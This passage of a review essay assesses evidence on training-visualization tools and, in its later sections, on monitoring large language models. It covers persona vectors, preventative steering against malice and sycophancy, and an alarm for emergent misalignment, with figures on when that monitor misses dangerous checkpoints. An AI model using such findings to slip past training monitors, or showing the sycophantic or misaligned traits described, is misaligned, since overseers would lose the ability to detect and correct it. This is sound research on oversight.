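| Transfer | 58.00% | 68.33% |
| All questions | 68.48% | 65.47% |
| Perceived difficulty of the material | 61.51% | 48.82% |
| Perceived burden from its presentation | 48.14% | 37.09% |
| Liking (out of 5) | 3.27 | 4.35 |

The students who used exploRNN rated the material as easier and liked it much more, but they did not do better on the test. Their total score was three points lower.

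Bäuerle and colleagues report that the text group was significantly better at recall (p = 0.028). This p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. They had predicted that the exploRNN group would do better, so a one-sided test in favour of the text makes little sense. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.056, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The text group also happened to be more motivated, although the analysis adjusted for this. The evidence that text is better for recall is therefore at most suggestive.

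The evidence for an advantage in deeper understanding is weaker still. The abstract describes exploRNN as particularly helpful for this, but the two groups were practically equal on comprehension. The ten-point difference on transfer amounts to about a third of one question and was not significant. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 69.54 percentage points for the text group's transfer scores, which is impossible for scores between 0% and 100%, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. Nor does the study show that the two methods are equally good. With fewer than 20 students in each group, a test can reliably detect only differences of nearly a full standard deviation or more, and many worthwhile teaching methods have smaller effects.

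Some of the exploRNN students said they hadn't memorized terms because they didn't need them to use the tool. That is reasonable, since anyone who works with these networks can look up the name of an algorithm. Bäuerle and colleagues also suggest that the students may have had an "illusion of knowing". A text has an obvious end, but a student using an interactive tool may feel finished after a few successful experiments, with much of the material still unexplored. The researchers didn't ask students to estimate their scores before seeing the results, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

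Even a clear result in exploRNN's favor would not have shown whether live training helps, because the tool combines it with animation, short explanations and a guided introduction, any of which might help or hinder learning. A better comparison would be between exploRNN and an otherwise identical version that plays back a recorded run.

### Partial results in ordinary data analysis

Researchers have studied progressive displays more rigorously in ordinary data analysis, where the computation counts or averages a growing sample of records from a large database. In *Trust Me, I'm Partially Right* (2012), Fisher, Popov and colleagues built a progressive system to find out whether analysts would trust partial results enough to act on them. Their study suggests that analysts can use such results to make decisions sooner. In *Exploratory Visualization Involving Incremental, Approximate Database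 Queries and Uncertainty* (2012), Fisher, Drucker and König found shortcomings in the standard display, a bar chart with error bars, and looked for better ways to show uncertainty.

*How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues, 2016) reports a controlled experiment with 24 participants, nearly all undergraduates. They explored three datasets about cars, wines and a census for up to 12 minutes each, and said aloud whatever they found interesting. Each person worked once with charts that appeared almost immediately, once with charts that appeared after a delay of 6 or 12 seconds, and once with progressive charts. The progressive charts took as long to finish as the delayed ones, but showed a first estimate at once and updated ten times.

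| Display | Insights per minute | Share of possible charts viewed per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.48 | 1.55% |
| Progressive | 1.36 | 1.31% |
| Delayed | 1.07 | 0.85% |

People reported 27% more insights with progressive charts than with delayed ones, a statistically significant difference. Progressive and immediate charts did not differ significantly. Participants also waited for the final version less often with progressive charts (46% of the time, compared with 56% for delayed charts), which suggests that they got what they needed from the estimates or decided early that a chart was not useful.

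In this experiment, Zgraggen and colleagues counted any observation about the data as an insight, such as that France produces more wines than the United States, and did not check whether it was correct. Someone who reports 16 insights in a session, five of them false, may understand the data less well than someone who reports 12 true ones. The researchers saw no cases where people misread the uncertainty, but they acknowledge that such cases are hard to detect, and that they don't know how much a chart would have to change before somebody withdrew an earlier conclusion. A few participants also saw benefits in waiting. One used the time to think, and another felt more confident in a result based on all the data.

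These findings only partly apply to network training. People watching a long run would probably also lose their train of thought if they saw nothing until the end, and an early view would probably help them abandon a bad run. But Zgraggen and colleagues shuffled their data, so every partial chart estimated a fixed final answer, with error bars showing roughly how far off it might be. A half-trained network has no such error bars, and its filters may still change. A training run can also last days or weeks instead of 12 seconds.

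### Confidence without understanding

A display that makes people more confident but no more accurate can do harm, because confident people are less likely to check their conclusions. The best-known evidence is *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using tools that explain a model's predictions, and ran a wider survey of 197. They concluded that data scientists trusted these tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the displays showed.

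These people build models for a living, so experience alone doesn't seem to be enough protection. But the tools explained finished models and did not show training. A live display might make the problem worse, because it shows hundreds of apparent events and its maps can contain patterns created by the projection. It might also reduce the problem, since users can see within a few minutes that their idea about a run was wrong, as Bob does. No study described here measured which effect is larger.

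In the study of CNN Explainer, a student gave the network a photograph of a pizza with bell peppers, and the network assigned probabilities of 0.71 to "bell pepper" and 0.20 to "ladybug". He suggested that a red dot in the picture might explain the ladybug result. The guess was sensible, and he could have tested it by painting over the dot and running the network again. Without such a test, viewers can easily mistake a plausible guess for something they have learned.

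Teaching tools could ask users to make predictions. *CNN Explainer* mentions earlier work that put short quizzes into algorithm animations. A training display could similarly pause before a change takes effect and ask what will happen, such as whether halving the learning rate will stop an oscillation, and how sure the user is. If someone is 90% sure of each of ten predictions and gets six right, both the user and the researchers can see the overconfidence. This would measure all the outcomes that matter for understanding at once, but it would probably make the tool less pleasant to use.

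### What case studies with experts can add

Researchers who build systems for experts can reply that short tests with students don't show how well the tools serve experts. An expert may spend weeks on one network, knows what normal behaviour looks like, and has a question that nobody could have put in a test beforehand. Stolper and colleagues followed their medical informatician for two months, while Sharma and Rawassizadeh tested each tool for about six minutes. *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems* also treats person and machine as a whole to be evaluated, in addition to the separate parts, and describes many questions about how to do this as open.

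Much of this reply is true. No quiz would have led to the diagnosis of the autoencoder in DGMTracker. The case is convincing evidence of understanding because the expert acted on his explanation, in effect making a prediction that could have been wrong, and the failures stopped.

Other expert predictions did turn out wrong. The same expert had first blamed a green image for the failures, and the experts using DeepTracker had suspected that two filters were important for recognizing gongs. In both cases, the display led experts to a plausible explanation that was incomplete or false, and only an experiment revealed the error. Many case studies end with an expert's explanation and no experiment, so readers can't tell whether the explanation is correct.

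Researchers also choose which sessions to describe in a case study, and they have little reason to include one in which an expert found nothing. The experts are often co-authors or close collaborators, as in Deep View, so they know the system far better than a new user would. The studies usually don't compare these experts with anyone who looked at the same run using only the loss curve.

A case study could test a tool while remaining realistic. Before changing anything, the expert would write down what they infer from the display, what change they would make as a result and what outcome would count against their inference. A colleague with similar experience would do the same for the same run using only the usual curves. The researchers would then carry out both sets of changes and publish every prediction, including the failures. Even five or six such runs would provide better evidence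 of whether live displays help experts understand training than another round of favourable ratings.

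## Do they lead to better networks or better control of training?

Improvements in a network should be easier to measure than improvements in understanding, because the training program already reports accuracy and running time. But few researchers who build these systems compare networks trained with and without them. Two reviews of VIS4ML cover overlapping literature but reach nearly opposite conclusions about how well the field has shown its benefits.

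### What 52 papers measured

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined how well the evidence in 52 VIS4ML papers supports the papers' claims, spending two to three hours on each paper. To be included, a paper had to present an interactive system, explain how a person could use it to change part of a machine learning model, and include some kind of evaluation. The sample includes DeepEyes, CNNVis, DGMTracker, GAN Lab and CNN Explainer.

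| What the paper contains | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| A case study | 52 |
| An action that somebody actually took | 27 |
| An action that an expert took | 15 |
| A description or measurement of an action's effect | 19 |
| A measurement of how well users performed | 8 |
| Monitoring or managing training as the person's role | 3 |

Twenty-seven papers report a real action, but in 12 of them only the paper's own authors acted, in examples they had designed. Another 15 papers only suggest what someone might do, and ten mention no action. Nineteen papers report an effect, but the effect is not always higher accuracy. DeepEyes, for example, reports redesigned networks that were smaller but no more accurate.

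Subramonyam and Hullman's main criticism is that a successful case is only an existence proof. It shows that a tool can help, but not that it helps on average. Suppose 20 people each use a tool on a different network. Three networks gain 2 percentage points of accuracy, and the other 17 lose half a point because of unnecessary changes. A paper could describe the three successes accurately, even though the average result is a loss of an eighth of a point. To estimate the average effect, researchers would need many more cases and a baseline for what the same experts would do without the tool.

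They also found that researchers often rely on the same few experts both to design a system and to evaluate it. Many papers use MNIST or other well-studied datasets, and treat it as a success when the display shows a known pattern. Researchers can easily build a tool around the patterns they expected to find, and such a tool may not reveal anything about unfamiliar data.

As Subramonyam and Hullman say, none of this is a problem in exploratory work. A researcher who invents a new display can reasonably begin with a few examples. They object to papers that go on to make general claims, or that cite earlier case studies as proof of the "great success" of visual analytics. Their criteria probably make the field look better evaluated than it is, since they left out papers without an evaluation. But most of the papers they reviewed didn't measure the benefit, so the review can't show that the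 benefit is small.

### What 184 systems can prove

Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*. They classified 184 systems from ten years of IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, and concluded that their survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning.

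In 60.3% of the papers, users took a concrete action inside the tool, such as changing a setting or correcting a label. In 12.5% they acted outside it, usually by writing code or editing settings. Another 12.0% only described an action users might take, and 15.2% reported none. Users therefore took real actions in 73% of the papers, compared with 52% in Subramonyam and Hullman's sample. Part of the difference may come from newer systems for language models, where a typical action is rewriting a prompt, which can improve an answer but doesn't change the network.

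Training gets much less attention than finished models. Xing and colleagues found that 118 of 184 systems deal only with developing models. (They report this share as 80%, but it is 64%. It reaches 80% if it includes systems that also deal with models already in use.) Of these 118 workflows, 95 display data from evaluation and only 27 display data from training. The most common action, found in 39 workflows, was adjusting hyperparameters, the settings that a person chooses for training. About 15 of the 184 systems let users save, restore or manage different runs. Without such a record, users can't easily tell which of their changes helped.

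Xing and colleagues explain the benefit of visual analytics with a cost-benefit argument from information theory. They describe model development as a search through all possible programs. Choosing a type of network rules out most of the programs at once, and training then follows a path through the rest. Each change to the learning rate or the data alters this path, and the developer needs information about the run to choose a good change. The raw data take far too long to read, while a few summary numbers leave out so much that the developer can seldom tell from them what to change. A plot takes about as long to read as those numbers and keeps more detail. They add that automatic search still requires human knowledge because it has its own settings.

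Whether a plot helps a developer find a fault faster depends on how often it points to the right causes, as an invented example shows. Suppose the loss curve leaves eight equally likely causes. Testing them one by one takes 4.5 tests on average to find the right one. Now suppose a plot of the activations narrows the eight down to two. If the true cause is one of the two, the developer needs only 1.5 tests on average. If it isn't, the developer has to test the other six as well, which brings the average to 5.5. If the plot points to the wrong pair 30% of the time, the overall average is 2.7 tests, still far fewer than 4.5. If it is wrong 75% of the time, the average is 4.5, the same as without the plot.

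Xing and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing a search can exclude good solutions. The expert who first blamed a green image for the failing autoencoder made this kind of mistake. A display could still help, but how much depends on how often it points to the right cause and how long people take to read it. None of the survey's 24 categories covers either of these, or whether an action improved the model.

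The choice of papers also leaves the survey without a comparison group. Xing and colleagues excluded work with no human interaction in the machine learning process, as well as empirical studies that didn't involve a concrete system. This makes sense for a survey of how people contribute knowledge, but it leaves out similar projects in which people worked without visual analytics, or in which an automatic method did the same job. The survey can therefore show which methods people use and for which tasks, but not whether those methods lead to better results.

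The survey shows that people can intervene in many ways and that researchers have built tools for most of them. It also shows where tools are scarce, including during training. The claim of unequivocal evidence goes well beyond these findings. It is also hard to reconcile with the survey's own list of open problems, which includes how to evaluate whether systems that only explain a model improve the eventual results.

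### Finding planted bugs with Umlaut

A few studies come closer to a controlled test, and the best is *UMLAUT* (Schoop, Huang and Hartmann, 2021). It presents Umlaut, a tool that looks for common mistakes in deep learning programs using ten automatic checks based on advice from experts, textbooks and course notes. Some checks run before training and the others during it. When a check finds a problem, Umlaut explains the likely cause, suggests a remedy (often with code to copy) and highlights the affected epochs on the loss and accuracy curves.

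Schoop and colleagues asked fifteen people who knew some machine learning but were not experts to each debug two short programs that trained a small network on CIFAR-10. Both programs ran without error messages, but each contained three planted bugs. Participants used Umlaut for only one of the programs, and had the same editor and unrestricted access to the web for both. The researchers varied the order of the programs and of the two conditions, and allowed 15 minutes for each program.

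| Planted bug | Effect on accuracy | Matching check in Umlaut |
|---|---|---|
| No softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities | Stays at chance | Softmax missing before the loss |
| Dropout of 80% | Falls by about 6–20% | Dropout too high |
| Pixel values from 0 to 255 | Falls by up to 5% | Inputs outside −1 to 1 |
| Learning rate of −1,000 instead of 0.001 | Stays at chance | Learning rate outside the usual range |
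| No ReLUs | Falls by about 6–20% | Missing activation functions |
| Validation images taken from the training set | Changes by up to 5% | Suspiciously high validation accuracy |

With Umlaut, participants found an average of 2.8 of the three bugs, compared with 1.8 without it, and fixed 2.5 instead of 1.5. Schoop and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004 for both differences. These values appear to come from one-sided tests, but the result is still convincing because two-sided tests would give about 0.008. Fixing one more bug out of three is also a large effect for 15 minutes of work.

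The study's main weakness is that every planted bug matches one of Umlaut's own checks, as the last column of the table shows. The results therefore show that people fix more bugs when a program points them out, but not how people would do with a bug that Umlaut can't recognize. They might do worse, since one participant admitted to examining the code less carefully when relying on Umlaut to find the errors. Adding a third program with a bug outside the ten checks would have tested this.

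The checks also work less well on other programs. *DeepFD* (2022), which presents a rival tool, tested Umlaut on 52 faulty programs. Umlaut flagged 50 of them but diagnosed only 14 correctly. The paper attributes many of the false alarms to programs that were not classifiers, and says Umlaut was designed for classifiers. The test did not include users, who might have recognized some of the false alarms.

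Umlaut's benefit may have little to do with visualization, since the participants' comments mostly praise the explanations and the code. The study can't confirm this, because the participants without Umlaut had neither its messages nor its plots. The study also doesn't test live steering. Some of the checks run after every epoch, but participants corrected the program and restarted training, which is outer result control. Training took less than a minute, so stopping a bad run early would have saved almost no time.

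### Correcting what a classifier looks at

DeepFuse lets users correct a network that relies on the wrong part of an image. It displays the network's attention, a heat map of the areas that most influenced each decision. Users mark the images where the attention is unreasonable and outline the area that the network should have used. DeepFuse then retrains the network with a second loss that penalizes attention outside that area.

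*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports a study with 12 participants, most of them experienced with convolutional networks. The researchers trained a network to classify people in photographs as male or female. They deliberately biased it by adding green stars to a third of the male training images, so that it would associate stars with men. In the validation and test images, only the women had stars. Participants corrected the network's attention on the validation images for about 25 minutes on average. Retraining took hours, so they saw the results the next day.

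| Network | Accuracy | Overlap of attention with the person | Images with reasonable attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Retrained without corrections | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Retrained with corrections (average of 12) | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points, 31 of which came from ordinary retraining. The participants' corrections added about four points, or 20 of the 500 test images. All 12 corrected networks beat the baseline, and the paper reports a p-value below 0.00001. The test uses 12 baseline results, although a figure caption implies that there was only one baseline network. If so, the study shows that the corrected networks consistently beat one particular network, and another random start might have produced a better or worse baseline.

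The stars also make the accuracy figures hard to interpret, because they marked women in both the validation and the test images. If the retraining used the labels of the validation images, a network could have scored well by learning to associate stars with women, which is the original bias in reverse. The greater overlap with the person suggests that the corrected networks did more than this. Test images with stars placed at random on men and women would have shown whether they did.

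It is also unclear how much the participants contributed to the improvement. DeepFuse uses an object detector to suggest which images have unreasonable attention and where the correct outline should be, and users can accept these suggestions. The researchers could have tested this by training another network with every suggestion accepted automatically. If that network had also reached 83%, the improvement could be explained by the suggested corrections, without any judgment from the participants.

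Before building DeepFuse, the researchers interviewed machine learning engineers. One said that looking at his network's mistakes was not really insightful because he could seldom do anything about them. DeepFuse gives people a way to act on what they see, but only on a finished network between two training runs, so the study provides little evidence about watching or steering a run in progress.

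### Designing small networks with REMAP

Like DeepEyes, REMAP helps people choose a network's design, but it compares many networks instead of looking inside one. It trains 100 small networks with random designs, which takes about four hours, and plots their accuracy against their size. The user picks a promising network and asks for variations, such as the same network without one of its layers. These train in the background for one to three minutes each.

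In *Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate* (2019), four experienced model builders advised on the design of REMAP and evaluated it two months later. They had up to an hour to find first the most accurate network for CIFAR-10, and then one with fewer than 100,000 weights that was particularly good at recognizing birds and cats. All four selected networks, but they wanted more precise control over the designs. The paper deliberately omits their networks' accuracy and has no comparison group, so there is no effect size to report.

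The paper nevertheless concludes that REMAP finds designs more quickly and easily than manual experiments or fully automatic search. Its main support for this is a worked example in which a fictional data scientist ends up with a sketch-recognition network with 8,300 weights and 91% accuracy. Two networks from the initial random set were about as accurate but had 16,700 and 412,800 weights. This is a useful reduction, but a program that tried the same number of random variations might have found a similar network.

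In the initial interviews, all four model builders said that a person would not improve on automatic search if the data were clean and there was enough time and computing power. Three thought that when resources are limited, people could help by directing the search towards promising designs. This is a sensible division of labour, and researchers could test it by comparing a person using REMAP with an automatic search, giving both the same limited time and computing power.

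Some later studies measure outcomes other than the quality of the resulting networks. *iNNspector* (2024) presents a tool for debugging networks and evaluates it with four people, two of whom had also taken part in its requirements study. They filled in a questionnaire about usability, usefulness, workload and their debugging habits. Sharma and Rawassizadeh didn't measure network quality either.

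### Measuring control of training

REMAP offers some control during training, because users can watch the loss curves of the new networks and cancel or reorder those waiting in the queue. The evaluation didn't measure whether this saved time, and Umlaut and DeepFuse weren't tested for time savings either. Better control could be worthwhile even if the final networks are no more accurate.

Suppose a team starts ten runs of 100 hours each, and four of them are hopeless. Stopping all four after 20 hours saves 320 of the 1,000 hours. If someone also stops a good run at that point because its loss has briefly risen, and the team has to restart it from the beginning, the saving falls to 300 hours. If nobody realizes that the run was good, the team loses a network. A study of control should therefore count both the hours saved and the good runs stopped by mistake. It should also include healthy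 runs, because people who expect to find a fault may damage a run that needs no help. The tests of Umlaut and DeepFuse did not include any.

Rao and Advani tested steering during training in their experiments with the robot arm, but a language model did the steering, so the results don't show what a person would have achieved.

### Other reasons a steered network might do better

People who use an interactive tool often train more networks than they otherwise would. If accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, someone who tries five equally good designs and keeps the most accurate will, on average, end up about 0.35 points above a typical run. None of this gain comes from insight, and much of it will disappear on new data. The data scientist in the REMAP example chose from more than 100 networks, and the expert in the GPT-2 case could keep trying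 new learning rates. A fair comparison would allow the same number of runs and the same hours of human attention with and without the tool. It would also count any updates that the steered run discarded by returning to a checkpoint.

Skill is harder to equalize. An expert who improves a network with a new display might have done so without it, as Veta and colleagues did with their unnecessary layer. Schoop and colleagues handled this well by having each participant work both with and without Umlaut. But they excluded experts, who might have spotted a learning rate of −1,000 in seconds. Experts might benefit much less, or more if a tool requires experience to use.

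Chance can also make steering look helpful. If the standard deviation is again 0.3 points and steering has no effect, a single steered run will beat a single ordinary run by at least half a point about 12% of the time. With ten runs of each kind, the steered average will lead by that much only about once in 10,000 comparisons. Comparing one run of each kind therefore gives weak evidence unless the difference is very large.

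The effect of live steering is also hard to judge because people usually intervene when a run looks unusually bad, and some bad moments pass without help. If the loss jumps from 2.0 to 2.6, somebody lowers the learning rate, and the loss returns to 2.0, the change seems to have worked even if the jump came from one odd mini-batch. Continuing a second branch from the same checkpoint without the change, as *LLM-ALSO* does, would show whether the loss would have recovered anyway.

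Finally, selective reporting can make a useless tool look helpful. Suppose a tool has no effect, but each attempt to use it has a 5% chance of producing an apparent improvement. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one apparent improvement is 64%. If a paper describes only that attempt, readers can't tell it from a real benefit. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally didn't explain how the cases were chosen. In one exception, the researchers said they had explored many possible analyses before settling on the ones they described. Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that researchers report how much time and effort it took to find their examples, along with the model's performance before and after each change. Such reports would still leave out systems that never led to a paper because they improved nothing, so the published cases probably overstate the benefit.

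## Do large models and automatic monitoring leave a role for the person watching?

The digit classifier has only 24 filters and 100 hidden units, so a person can look at all of them. Large language models make this impossible. Take an invented model with 60 layers, each of which represents a token with 4,096 activations. If every activation takes up two bytes, one million tokens produce

4,096 × 2 bytes × 60 layers × 1,000,000 tokens = 491,520,000,000 bytes

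or about 490 gigabytes. With batches as large as Marin's, the invented model would produce 16.5 terabytes of activations at every update, and roughly three million terabytes over a run as long as Marin's. Storage isn't even the main obstacle. Somebody who could take in a thousand activations per second would need almost eight years for the first million tokens.

A program therefore has to discard nearly everything before a person sees it, and what it keeps limits which faults anyone can find.

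### What a smaller record leaves out

Sampling keeps the full detail for a few inputs. Recording one token in 10,000 cuts the 16.5 terabytes per update to 1.65 gigabytes, which is still enough to show that a fifth of a layer's units never respond. But if a strange 500-token web page causes enormous activations, there is a 95% chance that the sample contains none of its tokens.

Summary statistics cover every token but merge the values. If a layer's 4,096 activations all equal 1 and one of them jumps to 1,000, their average rises only to 1.24. The maximum would show the jump, but not whether it happened in one unit or a thousand. Averaging over time causes the same problem. If a chart averages 100,000 updates into 1,000 points, a loss that rises from 2 to 10 for a single update appears as 2.08. Neptune's *Experiment tracker for foundation models*, a sales page for monitoring software, warns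 customers that they may miss half the spikes for this reason. Storing the highest and lowest values in each interval would preserve the spikes.

Alerts show the least of the training record, because a person sees nothing until a measurement breaks a rule. This works well for a handful of measurements, but if 3,000 measurements each raised a false alarm once in 10,000 updates, there would be a false alarm about every three updates. Stricter rules would raise fewer false alarms but miss faults that develop slowly. An alert is more useful if it makes the program save a checkpoint and the current batch, so that somebody can replay the moment in detail. This also avoids constant logging to disk, which Shah and colleagues describe as a potential bottleneck.

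### What large developers watch

The engineers behind OPT and Marin relied mainly on benchmark scores and a few curves. Similar evidence comes from OpenAI, which agreed in December 2025 to buy Neptune, a Polish company whose software records and plots measurements from training runs. OpenAI (2025) said the two companies had developed tools to compare thousands of runs, analyse measurements across layers and reveal problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI planned to integrate the tools deep into its training software to "expand our visibility into how models learn".

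Neptune's founder, Niedźwiedź (2025), describes the product more modestly in *We are joining OpenAI*, calling it a metrics dashboard and quoting an OpenAI researcher who does the same. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025), OpenAI had used Neptune's tools for more than a year to compare versions of its models. OpenAI planned to keep the tools for itself, and Ultralytics' *Experiment Tracking with Neptune* gives March 4, 2026 as the end of the hosted service for everyone else.

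In a product demonstration, Neptune plots activations, gradients and the overall size of the weights for each layer and step, then starts a new branch of a run after solving a problem. Neptune's *How to Monitor, Diagnose, and Solve Gradient Issues in Foundation Models* (2025) recommends tracking gradient size in real time to catch instability early. The OPT and Marin engineers used the same kinds of curves, but far fewer of them. Neither company's announcement mentions maps of embeddings or pictures of individual units.

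The purchase suggests that OpenAI finds such a dashboard very useful. But neither company has published how many faults it exposed or how much computing time it saved, so outsiders can't judge how much it improves training.

Anthropic also wants to know what a model is becoming inclined to do. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers need to look inside models to catch misbehaviour "as it happens in training and deployment", partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The system card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations on records from reinforcement learning. In another report on the same model, Anthropic discloses errors it found in its own training and monitoring processes, so automatic monitors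 need checking too.

### A trait as a direction

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to condense thousands of activations into one interpretable number. It treats a trait, such as malice or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), as a direction in a layer's activation space.

To find the direction, researchers prompt a model to answer questions with the trait and then without it. A second model discards answers that don't fit. The program averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts:

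persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

With only three activations, the averages might be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the persona vector is (2, 0, −1). Suppose fine-tuning then changes the model's average activations on ordinary questions by (0.8, 0, −0.4). Multiplying the matching entries of this change and the persona vector, adding the products and dividing by the persona vector's length gives 2.0 / 2.24, or 0.89. This equals the length of the change, so the model has moved directly towards the trait. A change of (0, 3, 0) is more than three times as long but scores zero, because it affects only the second activation, where the persona vector is 0.

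A program can calculate this score at every checkpoint and raise an alarm when it climbs. This doesn't require a visual interface, and a person only has to look once the alarm goes off. But if the change of (0, 3, 0) were a serious fault of another kind, the program would not raise an alarm.

These directions appear early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted them from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open language model with seven billion weights. Extraction already worked within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long initial training on general text. Adding those early directions to the finished model's activations still changed its behaviour in the expected way, but the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. A monitor for a long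 run should therefore probably recompute the directions from time to time.

### Adding a trait to keep it out

Persona vectors can also change what a model learns. In preventative steering, the program adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards:

activations used in training = network's own activations + strength × persona vector

A simple example shows how steering a network toward malice during training can prevent malice afterward. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a value of 3 along the trait direction and the network produces 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the network to 3. If steering adds 4, the total is 5, so gradient descent lowers the network's own contribution to −1, which is the value that remains after the program removes the vector.

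Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured the gradients and found a reversal of this kind for all six traits they tested on one model, and for malice on three others. Removing this part of the gradient weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, so the explanation is incomplete.

They also measured the side effects of steering. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open language model, on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters. The capitals represented a harmless trait that a developer might want the model to learn. Steering lowered the malice in the model's later answers from 91.9 to 37.5 on a 100-point scale, but the use of capitals also fell, from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering removed nearly all the malice and blocked the capitals too.

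In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) found a milder version of this trade-off when they taught the same model 1,000 recent facts. Learning new facts also made the model more likely to hallucinate. The table compares the two ways of bringing that tendency back to its original level.

| Training | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | About 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
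| Steering during fine-tuning | 79% |
| Steering the finished model | 37% |

Preventative steering hardly changed the model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the model got about 140 fewer of the 1,000 facts right. Chen and Arditi call the side effects minor, though the loss matters if the training was meant to teach those facts.

MMLU can also miss side effects altogether. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether steering changed how often models comply with harmful requests. On three models, steering against hallucination lowered the success rate of one set of such requests by 39 to 85 percentage points, although they still hallucinated at rates of 70% or more. Steering against sycophancy had smaller, less consistent effects. It raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9% on one model and raised compliance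 on a different test from 42% to 59% on the largest model.

Each of these results comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues write that MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, but they report a range of 58.0% to 62.9% for one model, so steering may have affected knowledge more than they say. Even so, someone who checked only the target trait and MMLU would have missed the change in the models' refusals, which is their main point.

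Several newer methods have the same goal. Inoculation prompting adds a written request for the unwanted trait during training. Samyani and colleagues (2026) report in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* that steering did as well or better in small tests. A commenter objected that some of the tests used only eight different questions to measure rare misbehaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) trains small add-ons for the same purpose and compares them with preventative steering. *VSPO* (2026) builds vector steering into reinforcement learning.

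### An alarm for harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, a problem called emergent misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for it that tracks seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten updates, a program runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and measures how far its activations have moved along a direction for each trait. A small statistical model converts the seven measurements into a predicted share of misaligned answers, and the alarm sounds if the prediction exceeds 6%.

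The alarm was calibrated for each of four language models using runs on four datasets, then tested on three other datasets. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous and 251 were safe.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 4 | 5 |
| One persona vector, for malice | 8 | 64 |
| Size of the change in activations | 52 | 5 |
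| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that activations contain information about a run that the training loss does not. The monitor also raised few false alarms, which matters because people soon ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. But it rarely gave advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it sounded before the bad behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. However, it takes much less compute than testing the model's answers at every checkpoint.

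The monitor also needs the right calibration. When calibrated on the original models, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger one, and recalibration lowered the misses to 16.4%. It failed to detect runs that started from already misaligned models. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld the harmful-advice datasets from calibration, the monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, but withholding a further set of dangerous examples raised this to 68.0%. The monitor can therefore detect danger in new data if its calibration included enough dangerous examples.

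Reading a model's answers may not be a safe substitute. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. In one of them, which reasons before it answers, the activations moved steadily as the share rose. Its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%, so a person who sampled them during training would have seen nothing wrong below that level. When the reasoning was switched off, the same model's answers also got steadily worse as the share rose.

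### Pruning, populations and fault detectors

Other automatic methods can make some of the design and settings choices that people would otherwise make. Pruning, for example, shrinks a network, which is what Pezzotti and colleagues used DeepEyes to do with the digit network. In the version by Han and colleagues, a program trains the network, deletes all weights below a threshold and retrains the rest to compensate. This reduced the Caffe digit network from 431,000 weights to about 36,000 without raising its error, compared with 93,920 after the redesign with DeepEyes. These counts slightly overstate pruning's advantage, because it leaves zeros scattered through the layers, and ordinary hardware gains less from those than from smaller layers. Pruning also can't add filters that a network lacks, such as filters for large areas of flat colour.

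Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, adjusts settings while several networks train at once. The program compares the networks' validation scores at regular intervals. Suppose four networks have learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and accuracies of 61%, 78%, 70% and 42%. The fourth network copies the weights and learning rate of the second, then changes the rate slightly, perhaps to 0.008 or 0.012, and all four continue training. Repeating this changes the learning rate over the run without anybody watching.

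Zhang, Lu and Deng present their interactive system as a complement to such methods, and the computing power these methods need is a good reason for this. Four networks need four times as much as one, which is practical for a digit classifier but hardly for a run that occupies 992 graphics processors. The method also selects networks by whatever score it is given, so if the validation images contain green stars only on women, as in the DeepFuse study, it will favour networks that rely on the stars.

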